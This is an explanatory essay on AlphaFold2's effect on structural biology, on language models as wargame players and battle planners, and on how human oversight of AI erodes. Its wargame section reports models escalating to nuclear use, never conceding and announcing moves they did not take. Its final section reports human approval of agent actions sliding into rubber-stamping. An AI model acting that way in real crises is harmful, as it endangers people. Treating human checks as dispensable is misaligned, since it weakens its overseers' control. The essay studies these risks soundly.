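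AlphaFold2 changed how crystallographers work, because a predicted structure can serve as a template for molecular replacement. Before the release, just under half of the crystal structures with no similarity to any earlier structure relied on this technique, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. For proteins that already had close relatives in the archive, it rose by only 5 to 7 points, from about 90%. By the end of the period, more than half of the structures solved by molecular replacement without a good experimental relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about a tenth of those with one.

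The prediction complements the experiment by making it easier and more useful. Unlike a radiologist approving a machine's report, a crystallographer has her own measurements as a safeguard, and a badly wrong template usually will not fit them. Small errors are harder to catch because the borrowed phases pull the result towards the template, so she has to look for places where the data do not match it.

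### Why the experiments continued

Structural biologists argue that experiments provide information that predictions lack. AlphaFold2 typically gives a protein's default shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein, or when their surroundings become more acidic. To see a protein's shape with a particular drug attached, a researcher can crystallise the two together.

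Hill and Stein also consider a less flattering explanation, that many structural biologists have permanent jobs and rare skills and may simply prefer to keep doing what they are good at, even if the results are now worth less than they cost. Experts who defend the experiment have an interest in it, and some are open about making a case. Terwilliger's message to colleagues, *The experiment is still very much needed (though AlphaFold helps a lot)*, presented his team's comparison as an article that "helps you make the case" for experiments. This doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

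As Hill and Stein point out, the continued success of experimental papers in leading journals is some evidence that the work is still valuable, but it is not very strong evidence, because the reviewers are often structural biologists themselves. A better test would be whether drug companies, which have no attachment to crystallography, still pay to determine structures experimentally when AlphaFold2 predicts them with high confidence.

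A later version of Hill and Stein's paper includes a survey that asked structural biologists whether they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation. According to *What Was AlphaFold?*, a very critical commentary on AI by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, 29% answered never, 42% usually not, and only 6% always or most of the time. The commentary takes this to mean that only 6% generally trust AlphaFold's findings, but the question was only about skipping validation, and a crystallographer can trust a prediction enough to start from it and still want to check it.

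Hill and Stein add that replacement may come later, as the programs improve and researchers come to trust them. Their data on structures end in early 2024, less than three years after the release. Laboratories that had just bought an expensive microscope or trained a student in crystallography would probably not have changed course by then.

### Evidence that researchers did change direction

Other economists have found larger changes by looking at individual proteins. Jerry Qian's working paper *AI in the Lab* (2026), as Hill and Stein summarise it, compares proteins within narrow classes. It finds that structural biologists moved away from proteins whose predicted structures had average confidence above 90, especially where few other scientists needed the structure. Hill and Stein looked for this kind of substitution in the field as a whole and did not find it. Both findings could be right,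 because the overall average would barely change if researchers dropped the best-predicted proteins within each class while the field also shifted towards classes that AlphaFold2 predicts well.

Mohnen and Gans reach a different result with 530,495 proteins. They measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and compared how experimental work on well-covered and poorly covered proteins changed after the release. For a fully covered protein, the release raised the number of deposited structures by 41%. Nearly all of this increase came from proteins that already had a structure, for which deposits rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and those that laboratories did solve tended to be close to proteins already solved.

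The 41% figure is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total, because it compares proteins with one another and work may have moved between them. It is harder to reconcile with Qian's finding, because in one study researchers avoided well-predicted proteins and in the other they did more work on them. Most likely, they were doing different kinds of experiment. Mohnen and Gans found that the extra work consisted largely of structures showing a protein in another shape or attached to another molecule. AlphaFold2 makes such experiments easier but doesn't replace them, whereas it removes much of the reason to determine a well-predicted protein's basic shape experimentally.

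The evidence on novelty is also divided. A commissioned study by Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that AlphaFold2 use is associated with more novel experimental structures. But researchers who like working on unfamiliar proteins have the most use for the program, so this association is weaker evidence of an effect than a comparison of the same proteins before and after its release.

Individual careers changed more than the field's total output. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found that the structural biologists published as many papers as before, but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and their publications in high-impact journals by 4%. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as their less-cited peers to use AlphaFold2 successfully, which widened the gap between the two groups. Lead authors on protein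 structure papers also became more experienced on average. Beginners may now get fewer chances to lead such work, but the average could also have risen because older scientists stayed longer.

### Effects on basic research and on drugs

Most people who use protein structures never determine one. To see whether AlphaFold2 helped them, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. Only 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure before the release. A prediction added little for these, so they served as the comparison group for the other 92%, which gained a predicted structure.

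The comparison had to allow for a large difference in popularity. From 2017 to 2020 the solved proteins had an average of 4.83 linked papers each and the unsolved ones 0.55, not counting papers on structure. Hill and Stein therefore compared growth rates. In a simplified form, their model is

E[Y] = exp(α + λU + τP + κUP),

where Y is the number of papers about a protein in a given year, U is 1 if the protein was unsolved before AlphaFold2, and P is 1 for years after the release. The quantity of interest is κ, because e^κ is the growth of research on unsolved proteins divided by the growth of research on solved ones. Depending on how they counted papers that covered several proteins, Hill and Stein estimated κ at between 0.150 and 0.224, a relative increase of 16% to 25%. By 2024 the increase had reached 35% to 40%.

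The increase is only relative. When every linked paper counts in full, the estimates imply that the annual number of papers fell by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones, probably because SwissProt's staff take a long time to add recent papers. If they began adding papers on unfamiliar proteins sooner than before, that could explain part of the relative increase. But research on the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, and by 2024 papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the program caused much of the change.

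The biochemist Andrea Pauli studies how sperm and egg cells join in zebrafish. Her group knew that a protein on the egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. Using AlphaFold, they identified a little-studied sperm protein, Tmem81, as a likely partner of two other sperm proteins, and proposed that the three together recognise the egg protein. They then confirmed this by experiment.

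Hill and Stein detected no similar effect on early drug research. They counted published tests of whether a candidate drug binds to a protein, and found a relative increase of about 2% for previously unsolved proteins. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the true effect could be as large as the one on basic research. The count also misses the many tests that drug companies keep secret. If there was no effect, Hill and Stein suggest it may be because a structure alone is not enough to start work on a drug. A company first needs evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which comes from years of work with cells and animals that AlphaFold2 does not directly speed up.

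### Where people still improve on the program

CASP accepts entries from automatic servers, which normally have about three days to return a structure without human help, and from expert groups, which have longer and can intervene. By June 2026, 195 expert groups and 74 servers had registered for CASP17, the 2026 round, according to CASP (2026). Few of the experts still adjust structures by hand. Most run AlphaFold or a system derived from it, give it a better selection of evolutionarily related sequences, generate many candidate structures and choose among them. They can also use the servers' predictions. An expert group that beats the servers may therefore owe its lead to extra time, more computing power or someone else's prediction.

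CASP's ranking method makes the human contribution even harder to judge. CASP's *TS Analysis* for the 2024 round, CASP16, ranks groups by their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model's score is above or below the average for that protein. When most entrants run similar programs, the standard deviation is small, so a group can come first with models that are only slightly better.

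For many single proteins, experts have little left to add. The organisers of CASP describe a jump in accuracy for single proteins in 2020 and another for groups of proteins in 2022, followed by an apparent plateau in 2024. They also list several areas where deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold, still performed poorly, including the binding of antibodies to their targets, which matters for designing medicines. The clear leader on antibody binding in CASP16 was an expert group under Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, whose method did not rely mainly on AlphaFold. Another weak area was RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. When CASP introduced RNA structures in 2022, the best groups used older methods and human guidance. In 2024 deep learning was usually still no better than the older methods, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

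The human skill in these cases is largely in designing a procedure that a computer can then run on the next protein. Early results from CASP17, which the organisers presented in Rome around the end of November 2026, fit this pattern. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *Chinese Research Team Takes Several First Places in International Protein Structure Prediction Contest* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, estimates the quality of their structures and picks the best. The supercomputer centre announced these rankings itself, and they do not show how accurate the winning antibody models were or whether expert groups as a whole did better than servers.

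General-purpose AI still has difficulty choosing among candidate structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own programs, on structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts at a protein.

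CASP nearly ended in 2025. Its website names the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a public body, as its sponsor, but Greener writes that the contest struggled for funding and that money from Google gave it a reprieve. Google owns DeepMind, which made the leading program, and was now helping to pay for the test of that program and its rivals. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold2, also sits on CASP's scientific advisory board.

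The rules leave a donor little room to influence the scores. Predictors submit their models before the experimental structures are public, and nobody may both compete and judge in the same category. Money could still affect which categories CASP offers, and a donor can stop paying when its priorities change. DeepMind's priorities have changed. In July 2026 ifeng, relaying a Financial Times report, reported in *Google Disbands AlphaFold Team to Focus on Gemini* (2026) that DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other teams. Nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left the company, and Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists were not alarmed, because the program had largely done what DeepMind built it for and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work.

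### What the program still needs from experimenters

The skill that declined was building a prediction by hand, which meant spotting a distantly related protein, correcting an alignment by eye or pulling a chain into shape on a screen. Whether the people who had this skill have become worse at it is unknown, since counts of papers and structures cannot measure it, but they now have little reason to practise. The loss seems to matter little, because the older programs still exist and anyone who doubts a prediction can check it by experiment, which was always the more reliable method. Researchers could also fall back on experiments if the prediction programs became unavailable, though experiments are slow and expensive.

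Losing the experimenters would do much more harm, partly because the programs depend on them. AlphaFold2 learned from structures that laboratories had spent five decades collecting. Its successors need examples of what it does badly, such as proteins attached to drugs or proteins that switch between shapes. They also need to be tested on new structures, because a program may do well on an old one only because that structure, or a close relative, was in its training data. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with other molecules attached, so that researchers could test such predictions (Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). CASP likewise has to ask laboratories for unpublished structures before every round. A new program, ESMFold2, has greatly enlarged the stock of predicted structures (Callaway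 and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*), but these cannot replace new experimental structures, because comparing one program's output with another's would miss any mistake that both make.

It is less certain that a shortage of experimental data limits the programs now. In the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral notes that structural data grow slowly but doubts that this is the bottleneck, given how much money the companies have. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has also said he does not think data are the problem. If they are right, better methods could bring further progress without many more experiments, but people would still need experiments to test the new methods.

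The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Mohnen and Gans found that since AlphaFold2's release, laboratories have produced more structures of familiar proteins in new situations, but fewer from unexplored protein families and fewer with new folds. Part of their explanation is that a laboratory that solves the structure of a protein unlike any other bears the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next program. Without public funding, laboratories may therefore have the least reason to carry out the experiments that would most extend a future program's range.

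## Wargaming and military planning, and what human players are for

Wargames are partly a substitute for experiments, because nobody can test a prediction about nuclear war the way a biologist can test a predicted protein structure. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) quotes Olaf Helmer, a mathematician who helped design one of the first political wargames of the Cold War, on this point. Researchers could not drop bombs on armies and factories to see what would happen, so they set up a model of the situation and had people act in it. Such a game mainly produces a record of the players' decisions. If a machine makes those decisions, the record may no longer be evidence about how people decide.

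### The parts of a wargame

Suppose a navy runs a wargame to learn how a blockade of an island might develop. The designers write a scenario that describes the political situation, the forces on each side and the events that led to the crisis. The players usually form teams, with blue as the navy's own side and red as the enemy, and choose their moves each turn. If blue sends a convoy and red fires missiles at it, umpires decide how many ships sink, using dice, tables, a computer or their own judgement. This step is called adjudication. The umpires may also add unexpected events, such as a storm or a leak to the press. After the last turn, the players explain what they did and why in a debrief.

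Some wargames are run to train people and others to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold. Panda and Reddie (2026) draw this distinction in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* and argue that the players' reasoning matters as much as their moves, even when the purpose is to answer a question. An analyst might want to know which intelligence reports the players ignored, or whether working in a team made them more aggressive, and much of this comes out only in the debrief.

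Computers took over the parts of a wargame in a rough order, starting with the easiest, calculating the results of combat, which was already arithmetic. In 1954 the mathematician Alexander Mood predicted that fast computers would let designers include many more factors without making a game harder to play. Programs that could stand in for the players arrived in the early 1980s. Writing scenarios and studying debriefs had to wait for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because both tasks consist mostly of reading and writing. Panda and Reddie would use these models to draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. They are sceptical about replacing the players with them.

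### Two Cold War games at RAND

Helmer and Mood worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that the US Air Force funded. In the mid-1950s RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each developed a wargame about the struggle between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both groups called theirs the Cold War Game.

The mathematicians wanted fixed rules so that they could play the game repeatedly and test strategies. The players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies based on five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sponsor sabotage and go to war, and they could see one another's boards. A table gave the damage from a hydrogen bomb as fixed percentages of a country's capital, population and armed forces. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who controlled a made-up Middle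 East, then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of imagined time and ended when atomic war broke out.

The social scientists thought this design ridiculous because it left out culture, psychology and history. In their own game, specialists on each region played its governments and could try anything those governments could have done. Players submitted their moves in secret to referees, who might leak part of a move, or a false version of it, to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. For the last round, 13 people, including three State Department officers, worked on the game almost full-time for a month.

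No side used nuclear weapons in any of these rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote in 1958 that the players had felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. When Davison ran a version of the game at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a staunchly Democratic student who had played the United States announced sudden sympathy for John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

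Emery attributes the difference between the two games to realism, which made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the games also differed in their players, pace, secrecy and rules. The mathematicians' damage table even seems to have rewarded striking first. If the attacker had not been hit that year and the target had not been hit the year before, an attack destroyed half of the target's capital and 30% of its population. The next line of the table, which covered other cases, put these losses at 30% and 15%. A player who understood the table might have attacked early even while feeling the weight of the decision as much as the social scientists' players did.

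Later games give better evidence that experts tend to hold back, but they don't make clear why. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games that diplomats, officers and civilian strategists played at MIT between 1958 and 1972, and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. About 65% of participants described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense. But they rarely gave moral reasons for their restraint, and talked instead about deterrence, practicality and reputation. Emery suspects that they also had moral reasons but kept them private. Their recorded arguments can't confirm this or rule it out.

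People played both games in the RAND episode, but some later writers have misread it as an early case of computers replacing people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites Emery for the claim that when the US military replaced human players with computer models, play became more rational but also more nuclear. Helmer did say that a player acts as "something like an analogue computer", taking in information and producing decisions, but he was describing a person. The mistake matters because the episode is evidence about people, not machines. It shows that people will start a nuclear war in a game if the game is abstract enough, so anyone who sees a machine do the same has to ask how much of the behaviour comes from the game.

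### Automated players in the 1980s

RAND did replace players with computers a quarter of a century later. In 1980 it began work for the US Department of Defense on a system that could play out a war between the superpowers with no human players. According to Davis and Winnefeld (1983) in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, the reason was that games with human teams were slow, covered only one scenario, lacked discipline and could not be reproduced. An analyst who wondered whether a larger fleet would have changed the outcome could not rerun the game with the same people, because they would remember what had happened.

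In the new system, a program called Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and another called Blue Agent made them for the United States. Scenario Agent decided what other countries did, such as whether to let a superpower use their bases, and Force Agent tracked the armies and calculated the results of combat. Red and Blue followed rules of thumb that drew on the work of military planners and specialists on the Soviet Union. Before choosing a war plan, each was meant to run a smaller game inside the main one to predict what its opponent would do. Each was also meant to change its plan as the war went on.

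The designers acknowledged that they didn't know how Soviet leaders would behave, so they planned several versions of each side, named Ivan 1, Ivan 2, Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. An analyst could run the same crisis with a cautious Ivan and then a reckless one, and see whether the outcome changed. Red could also act on a mistaken model of Blue, because Davis and Winnefeld thought such mistakes were crucial to understanding how wars escalate.

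*New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) emphasises another advantage of automation. The programs' reasons were explicit and reproducible, so other analysts could examine them and object. Human players often cannot say exactly why they did something, but anyone could look up the rule that had made Red Agent invade.

But a program of this kind can reveal only what follows from the rules that experts gave it. It might combine those rules in unexpected ways, but it could not show that real leaders would depart from them. The social scientists' players had revealed that kind of difference by acting more cautiously than their own writings suggested they would. Davis and Winnefeld more or less accepted this limit. They said that their method should not really count as wargaming, and that they hoped to capture most of the experts' contribution in the research behind the models,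 where experts who would once have played the game now helped to write its rules.

RAND still let human teams take any position in the game. Bennett and Davis (1984) report in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that experience with the prototype had raised very challenging questions about how to use people and machines together. Supporting automation did not mean rejecting the older kind of game. Andrew Marshall, one of the project's main backers in the Pentagon, had refereed the social scientists' game in 1956.

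### Language models as players

A language model can play a wargame without anyone writing rules of behaviour for it, because it has learned from a large amount of text, including histories and books on strategy. In an early comparison with people, Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. Over two moves, each team could choose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or calling up reserves. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts in this way on ten actions, and GPT-4o on nine. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and their members agreed with one another far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made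 no significant difference to the actions chosen.

These models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly for its method of comparing people and machines in the same game. Newer models might imitate different personalities much better, but somebody would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models and had them play only against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games in total. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

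At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in all but one of the games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation randomly escalated to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

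GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. When the game was due to end on a fixed turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. Payne warns that a model which looks restrained in one test may therefore be dangerous in another. He also notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could have caused part of the change. He adds that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding.

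Comparing 20 nuclear games out of 21 with Pauly's two out of 26 doesn't show that language models are far more warlike than people, because the crises and the rules were different. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but a player who made concessions while the other side attacked could expect to lose ground. Some scenarios also included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The game itself may have produced some of the aggression, as with the RAND mathematicians' hydrogen bombs.

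League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found signs of this in a small test. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border dispute between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even when one side had extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

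Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models produce data about language models, whereas wargames are meant to study human judgement under pressure. This objection is more basic, and would stand even if a model's aggression had nothing to do with the rules. A model's choices reflect the texts it learned from, and writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

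League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about people, but think models are worth studying too. If leaders are going to take advice from AI in a crisis, somebody should find out beforehand what advice it tends to give. They also note that human players differ in background, mood and alertness in ways no designer can control, and that a dozen games may take months. With AI players, researchers can run hundreds of games in hours and change one thing at a time, such as the model, the language of the instructions or the information each side has.

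Repeating a wargame makes the result more precise but does not remove bias. Suppose human leaders would use nuclear weapons in 10% of crises of a certain kind, and a model playing those leaders does so in 40%. A thousand runs of the model would give 40%, to within about three percentage points, but this is the model's rate, not the leaders'. Twenty games with people who behaved as leaders would usually give a result between 0% and 20%, which is less precise but centred on the right number. League and Dawson accept this and want to calibrate models against human play, historical cases and problems with known solutions. But there is no history of nuclear war between states to use, and models may simply repeat the history that does exist. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game.

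A language model's reasons are also harder to check than those of RAND's old programs. An analyst could find the rule behind a Red Agent decision, but for a language model's decision she has only the model's own account, which may be wrong. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. They had to write their assessments before they chose a move, so the assessments were not excuses for a choice already made, but they did not always lead to the moves one would expect. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 correctly described how its restraint was causing it to lose, and then carried on as before.

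The US Air Force intends to use AI players anyway. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame and can play against one another and with or against people. A year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that the Air Force would use AI on both the blue and the red side (Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood suggested building personas of commanders, and stressed that an adversary may think differently from Americans. An imitation Chinese commander would be especially hard to check, because China has not fought a major war recently enough to show how its commanders really behave.

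### Machines that write battle plans

In planning, unlike in a wargame, the commander wants the plan itself. An officer sending aircraft against a set of targets needs a course of action that will work, and has no particular reason to care whether a person wrote it. Planning is therefore a better candidate for handing over to AI, and the Air Force has tested this in two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, software teams build tools alongside the officers who would use them.

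In the second trial, DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making them about 400 times faster per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that not all of the AI plans would have worked (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). The errors were subtle, such as using a sensor that did not suit the weather. He concluded that for the foreseeable future people would have to check that the plans were viable and make the decision.

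The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be true if human plans often failed as well, but the official one does not mention that the software's mistakes took expertise to notice.

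DASH 3, in September 2025, involved seven software teams and officers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026) reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office. AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said that people would still make the final decisions.

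If other tests produce similar figures, officers have little reason to write such plans from scratch. A force whose enemy plans in seconds might also feel unable to wait 19 minutes. So it matters how reliable the trial is, given that its sponsor also ran it and announced the results.

The article does not report how many plans there were, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. It also compares the best AI system with typical human performance, and picking the best result afterwards makes that system look better than it is. If seven systems each submitted 30 plans, and each plan had a 90% chance of being valid, the highest score would average about 97% through luck alone. Luck could not plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but the top system might well do worse next time.

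The human score is surprisingly low. If more than half of the trained officers' plans were unusable, the problems may have been unusually hard, the time too short or the standard very strict. Any of these could be realistic. Officers in a war would also be rushed, for example. But without knowing the conditions, nobody can tell whether the officers would have done much better with another half hour.

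The results also do not show that the software had overcome the weakness the general described after DASH 2. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A system might score 97% under those conditions and still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people still had work to do on them.

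A viable plan may also fail once the enemy responds. A judge can confirm that the aircraft have enough fuel and that the weapons suit the targets, but testing the plan against an opponent who is trying to defeat it requires something like a wargame.

The trial supports the claims that software can produce many plausible plans very quickly and that experienced officers found them useful. Speed is easy to measure and hard to exaggerate by a factor of 20. Establishing the quality of the plans would require independent judges to score human and machine plans without knowing which were which, and the Air Force to publish the results for every system.

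Two trials in 2026 continued the series. In May the Air Force held a larger experiment called MASH. Ohlund said in July that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In the DASH trial that the Air Force reported in September, a US Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The organisers wanted to know whether the two services face the same decision-making problems, and they concluded from data on the crew's workload that they do (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). They also presented the trial as proof of a quicker way to develop and buy software. These reports do not answer the questions about the quality of the plans in DASH 3.

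### What is lost without human players

If AI plays every side of a wargame, no officer gets practice from it. Someone can read the report afterwards, but by Davison's account, the RAND social scientists became cautious only when they played through a crisis, after years of reading and writing about such crises. The evidence that playing improves judgement is thin, because it consists mostly of what participants and organisers said, and nobody measured whether the players later made better decisions. Caution is also not always right. But armed forces that use wargames for training have to believe that people learn from playing, and if they are right, removing the human players defeats the purpose of the training.

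AI could instead give people more practice. The last round of the social scientists' game occupied 13 people for a month, which few officers or diplomats can spare even once in a career. With AI to play the enemy, the allies and the press, an officer might play a crisis in an afternoon and try it again the next day with a different strategy. Professional Go players improved when they had a superhuman program to study with, because they kept playing. But a Go program only has to play well by the rules of Go, whereas an imitation enemy has to resemble the real one to be useful. An officer who practised for years against a model that never makes concessions might come to expect the same of real opponents.

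Without human players there would also be no new evidence about how people decide. Pauly could use games from the 1960s to study why leaders hold back from nuclear war, because the players were the kind of people who advised on such decisions then and still do now. Very few people in 2080 will be interested in how GPT-5.2 played in early 2026. League and Dawson expect that people and AI will make future decisions together. If so, games will need both, because a game between two models cannot show whether a tired president with ten minutes to decide would follow a machine's advice or overrule it.

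## How control passes in small steps

The US Air Force says people will keep making the final decisions about its battle plans. It could keep that promise and still lose real authority over the plans if the officers who approve them come to trust the software, have less time to check it, and forget how to write a plan themselves. Each change might be sensible when it happens. Competition with other forces and reorganisation around the software could then make the changes very hard to reverse.

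### Trust that grows with use

Programmers have left the best record of growing trust, because the software they delegate to logs every session. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes, edits and runs programs. Until August 2026 it asked for permission by default before each action, such as changing a file, but users could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

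Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of AI work without a stop (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, without a jump at each new model release, so better models do not seem to be the whole explanation. The median stretch stayed short, at about 45 seconds.

Selection could explain some of the apparent growth in trust. Programmers who find that the agent keeps breaking things may give up before the 750th session, leaving mostly satisfied users in the experienced group. Following the same people over time would show how much of the growth is due to selection.

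Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. In the terms of the mammogram example, they had moved from approval to a veto. That probably explains part of the difference. But when the agent doesn't stop for approval, it does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. People also interrupted because the agent was slow, or because they already had the help they needed. And nobody can tell from the logs how many of the other 91% of turns anyone was watching.

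The users had some reason for their trust. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The danger is that people will also trust the agent in rarer cases they have not seen. A programmer who has had 700 sessions without a disaster has learned a lot about how the agent handles ordinary work, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, disasters could still occur in as many as one session in about 230.

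### Too little time to check

People who have to approve every action soon stop checking each one carefully. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. To test whether people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. They refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

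A separate AI program that screened the same dangerous commands blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding a tester would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but somebody would have had to read every request.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and the company running the study was about to promote the program that outperformed them. Programmers presumably protect their own code better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the program.

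On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the program's review the default for individual and team subscribers. Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skipped permission checks altogether. Human approval had become a formality, which was the main argument for dropping it. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

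Users paid more attention to larger questions. When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. People may well judge a few large decisions more carefully than a stream of small ones, although some of these users perhaps liked the plan and only wanted it refined.

People find it even harder to keep up with complex tasks, because those involve more steps. Anthropic found that among customers who build its models into their own software, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Ideally, people would be more involved in the complex tasks. People may also become less involved in battle planning, because as officers like those in DASH 3 come to trust the software's plans more, the time a person takes will be harder to justify.

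### Competition between firms and between states

An organisation that would like to keep human checks may drop them because a rival has. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic review submit about 25% more code changes, though the effect could be smaller because the most productive programmers may have adopted it first. Suppose two software firms both want a person to read every change. If one stops and releases features a quarter faster, the other will lose customers unless it stops too, and both end up with less checking than either wanted. The bugs turn up later, and customers suffer some of the harm.

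Armed forces face stronger pressure to hand decisions to AI, because the slower side may lose a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US Department of Defense strategy for linking its forces in every domain. AI is meant to organise and analyse incoming information with growing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of work connects nuclear command and control to this effort.

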